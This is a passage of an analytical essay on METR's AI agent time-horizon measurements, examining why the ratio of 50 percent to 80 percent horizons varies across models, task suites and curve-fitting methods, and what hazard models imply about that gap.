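Some TH1 figures differ slightly from those METR first announced. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes in the August 2025 announcement that *tdko's Shortform* relayed, 26 minutes in METR's November evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and 27 minutes in the table. The model's ratio fell from 5.5 to 5.1, so differences of a few tenths between models mean little.

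### Which figures can be compared

Ratios from TH1 cannot be compared directly with ratios from TH1.1, because METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 for the new suite. Among the seven models with reasonably exact ratios on both suites, the ratio was higher on TH1.1 for five and lower for o1 and Claude Opus 4.5. A chart that used TH1 for older models and TH1.1 for newer ones would therefore tend to show a widening gap even if the agents had not changed.

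From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio nearly tripled on TH1, from 3.7 to 10.7, but rose by only about a quarter on TH1.1, from 6.0 to 7.6. The increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 was about 40 percent in METR's original announcements but is only about 12 percent on TH1.1.

The seven models' ratios also vary much less on the larger suite, TH1.1. They range from 5.0 to 7.6 there, compared with 3.7 to 10.7 on TH1. Much of the variation on TH1 probably came from the particular tasks and chance rather than from lasting differences between the agents.

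METR changed its testing software at the same time, replacing its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. When METR ran the TH1 tasks on both systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50 percent horizon rose from 122 minutes on Vivaria to 164 on Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR thinks most of the differences between TH1 and TH1.1 come from new tasks and random variation between runs, and a relatively small share from the software.

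The TH1.1 figures also differ in whether they include the March 2026 correction. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's ratio by a quarter, from 13.8 to 10.3, though the agent's results did not change. The figures for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several older models exactly match METR's January 2026 release, so they predate the correction. The rows METR added in February appear to predate it too.

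This makes it hard to tell whether Google's models improved. Gemini 3 Pro had a ratio of 5.5 before the correction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 3.9 after it. If the correction lowered Gemini 3 Pro's ratio by as much as Claude Opus 4.6's, the older model's ratio would be 4.1, and the apparent narrowing would almost disappear. The same problem applies to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, where a correction of 12 percent would explain the whole drop from 7.2 to 6.3.

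### The pattern within each suite

TH1 is the only suite with models from before 2023, and their horizons are too short to reveal much about the ratio. GPT-2's 80 percent horizon rounds to zero seconds, so the published figures show only that its ratio was above 3. GPT-3's could be anywhere between 3 and 6. GPT-3.5 is the first model with a usable figure, and its ratio of 3.6 is lower than any exact ratio for a later model on this suite. This suggests that the gap has widened since 2022, but the comparison depends on a single early model.

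From 2024 on, there are enough models to compare whole years. The median TH1 ratio is about 5 in both 2024 (ten models) and 2025 (thirteen models). Individual ratios in 2025 range from 3.7 to 10.7.

TH1.1 gives a similar result with fewer models. In the figures from before the correction, the median ratio was about 6.3 for the nine models of 2023 and 2024, and 5.9 for the nine models of 2025. This narrowing of about 6 percent is much smaller than the differences within either group. The 2025 ratios ranged from 5.0 for o3 to 7.6 for Claude Opus 4.5.

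The ratio began to rise in the middle of 2025, though the yearly medians don't show it. Of the five TH1.1 models from February to August 2025, four had ratios of 6.0 or less, and the fifth, GPT-5, had a ratio of 6.7. The ratio was 7.2 for GPT-5.2 in December, then 8.3 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 13.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

### The rise after o3

The rise is clearest among the models with the longest 50 percent horizons of their time. On TH1.1 with the old fit, the ratio went from 5.0 for o3 to 6.7 for GPT-5, 7.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.2 for GPT-5.2 and 13.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. In the ten months from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon grew about sevenfold and the 80 percent horizon only 2.6-fold. The 50 percent horizon therefore doubled every three and a half months, and the 80 percent horizon about every seven months.

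One commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post arguing that horizons were now growing tenfold a year, called this a big break in the trend because the two horizons had previously moved "in lockstep". Another pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon lay on the straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2.

The second commenter was right. The 80 percent horizon rose from 24 minutes for o3 to 55 minutes for GPT-5.2 eight months later. Two more months at the same exponential rate would give about 68 minutes, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 63 minutes before the correction and 70 after it. So the model's 80 percent horizon was roughly on trend, and its high ratio came from an unusually long 50 percent horizon.

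Its results on long tasks fit this description. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to Cotra. A separate question is whether its long 50 percent horizon reflects a real difference or comes from the way METR fits the curve.

Growth at 80 percent then sped up. Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, had an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, 2.7 times as long as Claude Opus 4.6's on the same suite with the same fit. In the year from o3 to Mythos Preview, the 80 percent horizon doubled about every four months. This rate may be slightly too high, because METR calculated o3's figure with the old fit, which tended to make 80 percent horizons too short.

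It is unclear whether Claude Mythos Preview also narrowed the gap. METR judged its 50 percent horizon to be likely at least 16 hours, which would put its ratio at 5.2 or more. To match Claude Opus 4.6's ratio of 10.3, it would need a 50 percent horizon of about 32 hours, but METR's TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours. Its ratio may therefore be half that of Claude Opus 4.6 or just as large.

### Models released at about the same time

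Ratios vary at least as much among models of the same period as between successive generations. The clearest case is early 2026, when METR used the same suite and the corrected fit for three models released within about two months of each other. Their ratios were 10.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3 for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The highest is 2.6 times the lowest, whereas the median TH1.1 ratios for 2023–2024 and for 2025 differ by only about 6 percent.

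GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same 50 percent time horizon, at 5 hours 42 minutes and 5 hours 50 minutes. At 80 percent, GPT-5.4's horizon is 54 minutes and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is 90 minutes.

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly identical 80 percent horizons on TH1.1, between 41 and 43 minutes. But Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer 50 percent horizon, at 5 hours 20 minutes compared with 3 hours 57 minutes for each of the other two.

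The two horizons sometimes have different record holders. In July 2025, Grok 4 had the longest 50 percent horizon on TH1, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the 80 percent record. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 still held the 50 percent record, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the longest 80 percent horizon even though its 50 percent horizon was only half as long as Claude Opus 4.6's. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been the better choice for dependable work on the kind of task METR uses.

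The ratio may also differ between developers. On TH1.1, OpenAI's ratios stay between about 5 and 8 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4. Anthropic's vary more. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a ratio somewhere between 8 and 14, Claude Opus 4.1 had 5.3 ten months later, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 13.8 on the old fit six months after that. For Anthropic's models alone, the gap could appear to narrow or widen depending on the starting date.

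An apparent trend can therefore depend on which models METR tests. METR warns readers not to treat its results page as a complete record of the most capable models. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI, and as of May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. With so few measurements in 2026, one more model with a ratio like Gemini 3.1 Pro's or Claude Opus 4.6's would noticeably change the apparent trend.

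The ratio has varied more than METR expected. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, looking six months ahead, METR expected 80 percent horizons to be around four times shorter than 50 percent horizons, unless agents became much more robust. Of the six models in the table from December 2025 to April 2026, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had a ratio that low. Claude Mythos Preview's ratio was above 5, and the other four were above 6.

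### The newest models

Models from the second half of 2026 are too capable for TH1.1. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks, and its summary gives no time horizon.

Press coverage of models on the newer suite, TH2, has mostly given one horizon per model. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the 80 percent horizon would be about eight hours with a ratio of 5 and about four hours with a ratio of 10. Both would be longer than Claude Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, so dependable performance has probably kept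 improving with either ratio. But the move from TH1 to TH1.1 changed some models' ratios by more than half, so a TH2 ratio for GPT-6 Astra would be informative only when compared with TH2 ratios for older models.

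## Is the wider gap of recent models real, or a product of the curve fit?

Much of the wider gap comes from the curve fit, at least for Claude Opus 4.6, which has the widest gap. METR's usual method makes the model's 50 percent horizon about ten times as long as its 80 percent horizon. With the same passes and fails, the ratio falls to about 5 if all agents share one slope, and to about 6 if each agent keeps its own slope but the fit allows for errors in the human times.

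These figures come from a March 2026 note for METR by Alexander Barry, who works on METR's statistical models. Barry gives horizons and percentage changes but no ratios, so the ratios in this section come from dividing one horizon by the other.

### How failures on easy tasks flatten the curve

METR's success curve rises very close to 100 percent for short tasks. But language models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and logistic regression is very sensitive to such failures.

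The fitting procedure finds the curve that makes the observed results most likely. A failure multiplies that likelihood by 0.5 if the curve gives the task a 50 percent chance of success, but by 0.001 if the curve gives it 99.9 percent, which has about the same effect as ten failures on tasks with a 50 percent chance.

Two curves could both give an agent a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours but differ in slope. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the 50 percent horizon is 5 times the 80 percent horizon, and with a slope of 0.42 it is about 10 times. On a task that takes a person 15 seconds, the steeper curve gives a 0.1 percent chance of failure and the flatter one 0.8 percent, so a failure is about eight times as likely under the flatter curve. A success hardly distinguishes the two, because both make success nearly certain. Ignoring METR's weighting of task families, it takes nearly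 300 successes on such tasks to cancel the effect of one failure.

Flattening the curve then moves the two horizons in opposite directions, because the agent's many results on medium-length tasks hold the curve in place there. Suppose an agent passes 65 percent of four-hour tasks, and the curve has to go through that point:

| Slope per doubling | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
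| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 7 h 23 min | 1 h 52 min | 3.9 |
| 0.4 | 11 h 42 min | 1 h 3 min | 11 |

A few failures on tasks that take a few seconds tilt the curve around the four-hour point. The agent then looks better at 12-hour tasks and worse at one-hour tasks, even with no new results on tasks of those lengths.

Barry tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This can only improve the model's record, yet its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, so the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon fell from about 10 to about 4. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50 percent horizon dropped substantially in this test.

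The failures on short tasks are real and matter to anyone who relies on the agent, but they are weak evidence about hour-long tasks. An agent might, for example, fail a small share of tasks of any length because it misreads an instruction. METR's formula has no term for failures that don't depend on length, so it can only account for them by making the whole curve flatter.

### No tasks longer than 30 hours

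Failures on very long tasks would normally keep the curve from becoming too flat. A flat curve predicts a fair chance of success even on tasks far beyond the agent's 50 percent horizon, so it fits poorly if the agent fails nearly all of them.

METR's TH1.1 suite has no task longer than 30 hours. Thirty hours is almost five doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent horizon of about one hour, but only 1.3 doublings above Claude Opus 4.6's. The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 still gives a 37 percent chance of success at 30 hours, so no task in the suite tests the part of the curve below 37 percent.

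This also explains why METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The longest tasks are less than twice that length, and many of the tasks longer than 16 hours have uncertain lengths. In a reply to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who does some work with METR said that around five of the 30 longest tasks had been timed with humans.

The suite has so few long tasks that a handful of successes can move a model's 50 percent horizon by hours. About 15 percent of the suite is public, including all five machine learning problems from RE-Bench. When Barry left out the public tasks, most models' 50 percent horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Its ratio of 50 percent to 80 percent horizon fell from 10.3 to about 8.4.

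Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one RE-Bench problem and passed three others in a quarter to a half of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all four in 86 to 100 percent of attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry considered the successes legitimate. He noted that Claude Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimization problems, which make up RE-Bench. So part of this model's long 50 percent horizon reflects a real strength, but only at one type of task that happens to be common among the suite's longest tasks.

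Individual groups of tasks can also make a curve too steep. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the LessWrong user shash42 pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60 percent of the tasks between one and two hours long, even though METR put its 50 percent horizon at 59 minutes. The model failed all six tasks between two and four hours long. Most of these were cybersecurity challenges, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training on such challenges because of their potential for misuse.

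Those failures pulled the curve below the model's results on somewhat shorter tasks, which probably made its ratio of 3.7 on the original suite too low. Much of the widening between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later models on that suite could therefore come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unusually steep curve. On the larger TH1.1 suite, its ratio is 6.0.

### The mistake METR corrected in March 2026

Until March 3, 2026, METR's own fitting procedure made every curve too flat. Instead of simply choosing the horizon and slope that made the results most likely, it maximized

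C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

for each agent, with C set to 10. The second term is the penalty on extreme slopes. It pulled every slope toward zero, which would mean that task length has no effect on success at all. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

The mistake generally made 80 percent horizons too short, especially for earlier models. It made 50 percent horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak ones.

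The tilting curve explains the difference between strong and weak agents. A strong agent passes most of the suite, so its results fix the curve at a point above 50 percent. A flatter curve through that point falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, which makes the horizon longer. A weak agent fails most of the suite, so its results fix the curve at a point below 50 percent. A flatter curve through that point reaches 50 percent at a shorter task length, which makes the horizon shorter.

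For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction narrowed the gap from both sides, which is why its ratio fell from 13.8 to 10.3.

The mistake's effect on the trend in the ratio is less clear. Because it shortened the 80 percent horizons of earlier models most, it exaggerated the growth of both horizons, and these two effects partly cancel in the ratio.

### Other curves for the same results

After the correction, the curve still had the problem with easy tasks, so Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. Several of them tolerate occasional failures on short tasks:

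- A ceiling multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a 0.5 percent chance of failure. Barry took the idea from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts.
- A Cauchy curve approaches 100 percent much more slowly than a logistic curve as tasks get shorter.
- A Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats an agent's failure on a task like a death.
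- Least squares keeps the logistic shape but minimizes the squared difference between fitted and observed success rates, so a surprising failure counts for much less.

Four other methods assume no particular formula. The simplest averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. The last option is a logistic curve with one shared slope for all agents.

For recent models, reasonable alternative curve fits lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of curve. If one curve produced both extremes, its 50 percent horizon would be 3.3 times its 80 percent horizon, but the extremes may come from different curves.

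The shared slope shows how little the ratio may say about the results themselves. With this fit, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of about 8 hours 21 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes, working backward from Barry's percentage changes. That is a ratio of 5.2, half the ratio that METR's method gives. But the two curves give similar chances of success at almost every length METR can test:

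| Human time of the task | Own slope (ratio 10.3) | Shared slope (ratio 5.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 seconds | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 51% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 26% |
| 120 hours (not in the suite) | 20% | 10% |

For tasks of up to eight hours, the two curves differ by at most about five percentage points. They differ most at the longest task lengths, where the suite has few tasks or none. To decide between a ratio of 5 and 10 for this model, METR would have to measure its success rate to within a few points at each task length, or test it on much longer tasks.

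Some of Barry's alternatives still support the larger ratio, however. The ceiling lowers it only to about 8.8, and the Weibull curve to about 9.9. One method that uses no formula fits a line to the results around each task length and gives an 80 percent horizon of about 67 minutes, close to METR's 70. The logistic shape therefore doesn't fully explain the short 80 percent horizon, since the recorded success rate does drop to about 80 percent at a little over an hour.

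The choice of curve affects the growth rate of 50 percent horizons less than it affects the gap. In a reply to *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth. The 50 percent horizons in the trend span a several-thousandfold range, so errors of 35 percent barely affect it, but they matter more for the ratio between the two horizons, which varies much less.

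### Errors in the human times

Even if the curve had the right shape, errors in the human times would make it too flat. Suppose an agent's curve has a slope of 0.6, and a group of tasks is listed at its 80 percent horizon. If a task really takes four times as long as listed, the agent's chance of success is 55 percent instead of 80. If it takes only a quarter of the listed time, the chance is 93 percent. The gain is smaller than the loss because success can't exceed 100 percent. With equal numbers of both kinds of task, the agent would pass 74 percent of them, and the estimated 80 percent horizon would be too short.

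For the longest tasks, errors in METR's estimates of task length tend to make the 50 percent horizon too long. The tasks with the longest listed times are more likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, just as the highest exam scores tend to include some luck.

Barry estimated the size of these errors from tasks that several people had completed, and from tasks with both a researcher's estimate and a measured time. About 80 percent of single timed attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four.

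He then used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). He added more error to the human times, created 200 altered datasets for each amount of added error, and refitted the curves to see how the horizons change as the error grows. Extending that trend backward gives an estimate of the horizons with no error in the human times.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the results are:

| Curve | 50% / 80% before adjustment | Ratio | 50% / 80% after adjustment | Ratio |
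| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own slope (METR's method) | 11 h 59 min / 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 7 h 38 min / 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
| Own slope with ceiling | 11 h 13 min / 1 h 17 min | 8.8 | 7 h 4 min / 1 h 25 min | 5.0 |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min / 1 h 8 min | 9.9 | 6 h 49 min / 1 h 14 min | 5.5 |
| Shared slope | 8 h 21 min / 1 h 36 min | 5.2 | 7 h 51 min / 1 h 30 min | 5.2 |

The adjusted horizons come from Barry. The ratios are calculated from his horizons, and the unadjusted horizons in the last three rows from his percentage changes.

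Before the adjustment, the ratio ranges from 5.2 to 10.3 depending on the curve. Afterward, all four curves give a ratio between 5 and 6, or between 4.4 and 5.3 on private tasks alone. This agreement among the curves is the best evidence that the ratio of 10 is too high.

It is still fairly weak evidence, because SIMEX extrapolates to a situation that nobody has observed. When Barry doubled the amount of error in the data, the 50 percent horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled. For frontier models, he could not rule out a reduction of up to 60 percent in the 50 percent horizon, or an increase of up to 50 percent in the 80 percent horizon. With these ranges, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 2.7 to 10.3.

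The published ratios of older models also need adjusting before they can be fairly compared with the adjusted ratio of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Barry, errors in the human times had little effect on 50 percent horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, but made 80 percent horizons too short for all models, perhaps by about 20 percent. An older model with a published ratio of 6 would then have an adjusted ratio of about 5. On these rough numbers, the gap widened from about 5 to between 5 and 6, instead of from 6 to 10. I would not read much into the remaining difference.

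In a simpler check of how much badly overestimated human times lengthen the 50 percent horizon, Barry reduced every human time above eight hours to eight hours. Recent models' 50 percent horizons fell by only 10 to 15 percent, and some stayed above eight hours.

Errors in the listed task times could also all go in the same direction. ErnestScribbler suggested that METR may have used stronger professionals for harder tasks, which would make the listed times for those tasks too short. Success rates would then fall over fewer doublings of task length than they should, so the curves would look too steep and the ratio too small, the opposite of the effect of random errors. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

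The treatment of human times may also explain why Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that METR's 80 percent horizons were ten times too long. Kwa replied that METR fits the curve to all attempts at all tasks, not just typical ones, so differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length already affect its shape. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong.

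Moss's model gives an 80 percent horizon of about 5 minutes for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 42 minutes from METR. A similar model built by the statistician who works with METR gave recent leading AI models 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. Two fairly similar approaches therefore differ by more than a factor of ten. The statistician's best guess was that Moss had treated errors in researchers' time estimates as real differences in difficulty, whereas the statistician's model calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed. If that is right, Moss's very large ratios are mostly another result of uncertain task lengths.

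### What the shared slope does and doesn't show

Barry compared the curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. For each agent and each task family, he fitted each curve without that agent's results on that family, then used it to predict them. He left out whole families because tasks within a family are so similar that results on one are a good predictor of results on the others. The shared slope had the lowest error on both of his measures, although several other curves had nearly as low an error.

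This agrees with the comparison by Nguyen and Fithian, in which the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 scores. They then used the shared slope as their baseline instead of METR's standard method.

Barry first tried pulling each agent's slope part of the way toward the average, which would be the best approach if slopes differed somewhat but the estimates were noisy. Predictions kept improving the harder he pulled, and the limit of that process is a single slope shared by all agents. This strengthens the result, because a partial pull should have done better than a complete one if the agents' true slopes differed a lot.

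Separate slopes are therefore too noisy to improve predictions, but the agents' true slopes may still differ. A real difference can be too small to detect with about 80 task families, or it can affect only one or two models and hardly change the overall average. Pulling every slope toward one average would also erase a gradual trend.

Another result suggests that the slopes add little. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 calculated 50 percent horizons from each model's overall accuracy and a constant slope of 0.7, without using data on which tasks the model had passed. The exponential trend still appeared. For most purposes, then, one number per agent contains nearly all the information in METR's chart, and the ratio between the 80 and 50 percent horizons depends on the little that remains.

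A LessWrong discussion titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that this remainder reflects a real trend in slopes, and asks whether AI slopes would catch up with the slope for humans. Its author considered the trend quite noisy, but found it statistically significant for OpenAI's models. Across companies, it became significant only when Claude Opus 4.5 was included.

That is a weak basis for a general trend. Claude Opus 4.5 has a ratio of 10.7 on METR's original suite but 7.6 on the larger one, both calculated before METR corrected its fitting mistake. A result that depends on this one model could easily disappear with better data. The trend among OpenAI's models is harder to dismiss, but the published ratios on TH1.1 rise only modestly, from 5.7 for GPT-4 to 6.3 for GPT-5.4.

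### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All these logistic fits assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that this isn't true on METR's tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AIs than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

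They found this by letting the data determine how human time translates into difficulty. Their simpler model is

chance of success = σ(α − β f(log₂ t))

where α is the agent's ability, β is a slope that all agents share, and f is a smooth function that converts human time into difficulty. The function can bend, but it can't fall as tasks get longer. Their second model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and tasks in the same family to resemble each other. Both models had better scores than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures.

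Barry had also tried a flexible curve of this kind, but it did no better than the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because he fitted a separate curve for each agent. When all agents share a single function, 26 sets of results help determine its shape.

At an agent's 50 percent horizon, the input to σ is zero, so difficulty equals α/β. At the 80 percent horizon, the input is 1.386, so difficulty equals (α − 1.386)/β. In this model, the two horizons are therefore 1.386/β apart in difficulty for every agent. The ratio between the two times depends on how quickly difficulty rises with time, so it is much larger on the flat stretch, where difficulty hardly rises.

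Suppose β is 0.6, and difficulty rises by one unit per doubling, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only half a unit. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens as agents improve:

| 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 24 seconds | 5 |
| 8 minutes | 48 seconds | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 94 seconds | 19 |
| 2 hours | 20 minutes | 6 |
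| 4 hours | 48 minutes | 5 |

The ratio almost quadruples and then returns to where it started, although only the agent's ability changes from row to row. Someone who saw only the first three rows would conclude that agents were becoming less dependable relative to their best work, and would conclude the opposite from the last three.

METR's published ratios should move less than this, because METR fits a straight-line relationship through tasks of all lengths, which averages over the flat stretch. But some of the effect probably remains. On TH1.1, the models of 2023 and 2024 had 50 percent horizons mostly between 3 and 40 minutes, so the flat stretch may have inflated their ratios. The decline to 5.0 for o3 could be partly because its 50 percent horizon, about two hours, was past that stretch.

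The flat stretch can't explain the later rise, however. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 all have 80 percent horizons above 45 minutes, so both of their horizons lie beyond the flat stretch, where the ratio should be smaller. Nguyen and Fithian's fits also nearly match the shared-slope curve for the strongest AIs. If anything, allowing for the flat stretch would lower the ratios of older models and make the recent widening look larger. Claude Opus 4.6's high ratio is more likely due to failures on easy tasks, the lack of very long tasks, and errors in the human times.

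The same problem could return with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours, and new tasks could easily create another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. If the ratio changes as agents reach that range, METR would need to check how difficulty varies with length there before attributing the change to the agents.

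## What sets the size of the gap?

A ratio of about 5 between the two horizons could arise in two ways. Errors may accumulate, because a longer task gives the agent more chances to make a mistake it can't undo. Or tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, so that an agent consistently solves some one-hour tasks and consistently fails others. Either would make the success rate fall gradually as tasks get longer, so METR's success curve can't show which is happening. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish them, because random errors make an agent's results vary between attempts and differences between tasks don't.

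### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, worked out the simplest version of accumulating errors. In this model, an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Statisticians call this risk the hazard: the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. With a constant hazard λ,

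chance of success = e^(−λt)

where t is the human time of the task. The 50 percent horizon is then the agent's half-life, as with a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work therefore has only a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work.

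Setting the chance of success to 0.5 and then to 0.8 gives the two horizons:

t₅₀ = −ln 0.5 / λ

t₈₀ = −ln 0.8 / λ

t₅₀ / t₈₀ = ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 = 3.1

If an agent's hazard is constant throughout a task, it cancels out when the 50 percent horizon is divided by the 80 percent horizon. In this model the ratio is 3.1 for every agent, however capable, so the gap can never narrow or widen. If the hazard halves every seven months, both horizons double every seven months, which is how Ord explained METR's nearly identical doubling times.

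Ord compared the prediction with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose ratio was about 4, and judged the difference to be within the margin of error. That was fair for a single model. But every model with a reasonably exact published ratio is above the predicted 3.1, with a typical value of 5 or 6, and random noise alone would have put some of them below it.

METR's use of a logistic curve could explain a small part of the excess. If the hazard is constant, the odds of success fall at least as steeply as on a logistic curve with a ratio of 4. A logistic fit to such data should therefore give a ratio of 4 or less, but most published ratios are higher.

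### A risk that falls during the task

A Weibull curve adds one parameter, the shape k, which lets the hazard change as the task goes on:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The ratio becomes

t₅₀ / t₈₀ = 3.1^(1/k)

and again depends on only one parameter:

| Shape k | Horizon ratio |
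| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.6 |
| 0.37 | 21 |

A ratio of 5 therefore corresponds to a Weibull shape parameter of about 0.7, meaning that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that this happens in February 2026, after Weibull fits to METR's data gave every agent a shape below 1. The shapes clustered around 0.6 and changed little as agents improved, and nearly all the progress came from the timescale. So these fits, too, show no clear trend in the ratio.

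*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that these estimates range from 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. This range corresponds to ratios between 3.5 and 6.6, a span that includes most of METR's published figures.

Claude Opus 4.5 didn't fit the pattern. It had a very long 50 percent horizon but an ordinary 80 percent one, so Ord expected an unusually low Weibull shape parameter. The fit instead gave a shape similar to the other models', which he found puzzling and attributed to noisy data. Zhao's logistic fit to the older TH1 data also gives this model an ordinary ratio of 50 to 80 percent horizons, about 4 compared with METR's 10.7. But Zhao's fit also gives a much shorter 50 percent horizon, so the two analyses probably differ in which runs they count.

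The lowest shape in these fits, 0.37, belongs to the people who attempted METR's tasks. In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20 percent of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, the figure at 12 hours would be only 0.4 percent. (Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25 percent, because it halves the chance with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

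If the ratio of 21 measured dependability, skilled professionals would be far less dependable than AI agents, which is hard to believe. People may be better than agents at recovering from their mistakes, but Ord suggested a more convincing explanation, that the human data combine people of different ability. Weaker participants fail even on fairly short tasks, so most successes on long tasks come from the stronger ones. The combined curve then looks like a falling hazard even if no individual's hazard falls. Ord added in a footnote that differences between tasks could have the same effect on AI agents' curves.

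### Two agents with the same horizon

Two agents can both have a 50 percent horizon of one hour but differ in how consistently they solve a given task. On a large set of one-hour tasks, agent A might solve every task in half of its attempts, while agent B always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

If the user can recognize a correct result, giving agent A a second attempt raises its success rate from 50 to 75 percent, while a second attempt doesn't help agent B. But one trial is enough to find out whether agent B can do a particular task, because later attempts will have the same result.

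Agent B can also have a large horizon ratio, even though it always gets the same result on the same task. Suppose it solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. One-hour tasks vary in difficulty, and some are as hard as a typical ten-minute task or a typical six-hour task. If difficulty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and about two-thirds of tasks are within a factor of seven of the typical difficulty for their length, agent B's 80 percent horizon is 12 minutes and its ratio is 5.

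A mix of easy and hard tasks can also look like a falling hazard. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is 20 minutes on the harder half of the tasks and ten hours on the easier half. Its overall success rate is 80 percent at 14 minutes and 50 percent at 73 minutes, a ratio of 5.2. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails nearly all of the harder ones, and its remaining successes come from the easier ones, where the hazard was always low. A Weibull fit would give a shape parameter below 1, even though the hazard never falls during any task.

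Zhao proved more generally that any logistic success curve with a ratio of 4 or more can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. In Zhao's model, the same curve could also come from hazards that rise during each task or, if the ratio is above 4, from hazards that fall slowly enough. So a ratio of 5 requires a falling hazard only if all tasks of the same length are equally hard for the agent. A ratio below 4 implies a rising hazard.

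### Always, never and sometimes

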